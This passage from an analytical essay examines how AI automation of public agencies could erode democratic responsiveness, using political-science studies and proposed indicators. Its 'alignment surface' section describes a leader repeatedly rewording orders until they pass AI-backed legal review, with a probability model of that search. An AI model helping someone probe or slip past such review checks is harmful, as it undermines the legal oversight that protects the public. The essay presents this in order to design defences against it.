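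No leader plans the result in the 2028–2045 scenario, whereas in Turkey opponents could name the man who was gaining power and campaign against him. The scenario also leaves journalists and opposition parties free. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) describes gradual decay as damage to three things at once: competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law in courts and administration. Automation would mainly damage the rule of law in administration, so someone who monitored only elections and press freedom could easily miss it.

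Bermeo is fairly optimistic that opponents can regain power while elections remain competitive. Two of her examples from 2015 later had very different outcomes. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa said he wouldn't run again, and in 2018 voters restored the presidential term limits that his party had abolished. In Venezuela, the opposition won control of the legislature, but the supreme court annulled most of what it passed. The election led to almost no change in policy, though in this case everyone could see who was responsible.

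### Procedures that the next government inherits

Automation could also help a leader who wants to weaken democracy. Peterson argues that when one government builds procedures to keep its AI within the law, a later government can learn to get around them.

Language models give uncertain answers, so an agency that relies on one needs a way to defend its decisions. It sets thresholds, standard reasons and record-keeping rules, and each proposed action then either passes review or is flagged. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface". A stable boundary helps inspectors see when an official has crossed it. But a new executive can also study it by repeatedly rewording an order and checking whether it passes. The orders that pass may not be clearly illegal, because the law is often vague or disputed.

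Peterson models this as a search. In simplified form, suppose each attempt has a probability *q* of producing a harmful order that passes review and stays in force long enough to matter. If an executive makes *n* independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q* is one in a thousand. An executive who tries 20 versions in each of 10 offices makes 200 attempts and has an 18% chance of success. If the same review system covers 50 offices, the executive makes 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to 63%. If standard procedures also double *q* by making reviewers' reactions easier to predict, the chance rises to 86%.

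Standard procedures and good records also make outright lawbreaking harder to hide. Peterson expects this benefit to shrink as standardisation increases, while the procedures keep getting easier to exploit, so past some point more standardisation would do more harm than good. He would keep the records that auditors need but limit how many drafts officials can test, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out policy, and make bad decisions quick to overturn. In the example, cutting the attempts from 20 to 2 per office would bring the chance back down from 86% to 18%.

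Undoing such a system could be difficult. Peterson expects agencies to automate quickly under pressure, such as a crisis or a demand for savings. He expects later governments to reverse only part of that automation. Each further reversal costs money and disrupts a working service, so even a government that saw the danger might stop too early.

The argument rests on a formal model without data, and the model assumes that standardisation makes procedures easier to exploit. Peterson concedes that clearer rules could instead leave less of the law in dispute, which might cancel the effect. The cancelled American humanities grants don't fit his account well either, because the DOGE employees largely bypassed the agency's judgement rather than learning an inherited review process. The records they left helped the grant holders win in court.

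### Whether policy follows opinion

Researchers can look for a loss of influence by measuring how far policy follows public opinion. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2009), Soroka and Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat. When the government spends less on something than people want, they call for more. As spending rises, they call for less of an increase. A simplified version is:

*R* = *W* − *P*

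next year's change in *P* = *g* × *R*

*P* is what the government spends, *W* is what the public wants it to spend, and *R* is the gap between them. The government's responsiveness, *g*, is the share of the gap it closes each year. Suppose people want £110 a head spent on disability support and the government spends £100. If *g* is 0.3, spending rises by £3 in the first year, and the gap falls to £1.70 after five years. If *g* is 0.05, the gap after five years is still £7.70. A lasting fall in *g* would suggest that voters were losing influence, although a debt crisis could also lower *g*.

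Soroka and Wlezien find that government spending responds to public opinion, and that the public adjusts its demands as spending changes. To do so, people need some idea of what the government has done. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, they explain that television and newspapers give a good signal of where national policy is heading. But few journalists would notice a changed number in an automated system's settings file, so automation might weaken the public's response to policy before it weakened the government's response to the public.

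Data for such studies are scarce. Soroka and Wlezien knew of only three countries, Canada, Britain and the United States, with long and directly comparable records of public opinion on many kinds of spending. The surveys ask only whether people want more or less spending, so they give no amount for *W*. Wlezien also warns that in some policy areas, calls for more spending are unrelated to what the government already does. Total spending also doesn't show who gets the money. A government could raise its disability budget as voters wished while its software kept refusing people whose disabilities are worse on some days than others.

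Responsiveness was also unequal long before governments used modern AI. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States from 1981 to 2002. It found that, after accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on which changes happened.

Critics think this exaggerates the problem. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the middle and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals in Gilens and Page's data. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens and Page reasonably reply that people who get what they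 want only because richer people want it too have no influence of their own.

Low responsiveness in 2040 would therefore not show that AI had caused it. Researchers would also need measurements of the same policy areas, taken in the same way before automation, and a comparison with similar areas that automated later.

### Results that could go either way

It is fair to object that a scenario in which everything looks normal can't be refuted. Good services fit it, since Kulveit and colleagues expect good services, and bad ones could pass for early signs of neglect. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find an outside standard for measuring how well a society serves its people. They suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in law and policing, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. The first two could change a great deal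 without voters losing any influence. The last is what matters, but testing it requires more specific measures, such as these:

| Indicator | Evidence that voters are losing influence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first documented warning to a correction for everyone affected | It grows as agencies automate | It shrinks, because one change corrects every case |
| Share of wrong decisions that appeals put right | It falls | It holds steady or rises |
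| Policy change after a new government takes office | Automated agencies change less than others | They change as much, or faster |
| Disputed measures that survive review after a change of government | More survive where automated review is widespread | No more survive there |

Past scandals give a starting point for the time to correction. Robodebt took almost five years to correct, while Britain's child benefit error took only weeks. This measure includes only errors that somebody found, so an agency that stopped looking for them would seem to have improved. Regularly checking randomly chosen decisions would reduce that problem.

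If tribunals overturn fewer decisions on appeal, the agency may be making fewer mistakes, or the tribunals may be deferring to its software. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year, and independent checks of a random sample suggest that 10,000 of those refusals are wrong. Appeals correct 3,000 of them, or 30%. After automation, only 4,000 refusals are wrong, but appeals correct just 600, or 15%. Uncorrected mistakes have fallen from 7,000 to 3,400, so claimants as a group are better off, but a person who is wrongly refused is half as likely to have the decision corrected. Relative disempowerment would produce this pattern, and an agency that published only its accuracy would report a success.

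The fairest test of whether elections still affect policy is whether new governments carry out specific promises, since a government may leave a policy alone because it agrees with it. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked more than 20,000 promises from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that many governing parties were highly likely to keep theirs. Researchers could repeat this for promises that depend on automated agencies and compare the results with those for other promises of similar cost.

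Peterson predicts that the effect will be strongest where officials can test drafts quickly and reviewers work closely with the people carrying out the policy, and weaker where AI only advises. If disputed measures survived equally often in all these settings, his explanation would probably be wrong.

Changes of government may be ten years apart, so the tests that depend on them might not give a clear result until most of the experienced caseworkers have left. Agencies can measure correction times and appeals every year. Those that haven't yet automated could start recording them now, while they can still see how well people correct mistakes without the software.
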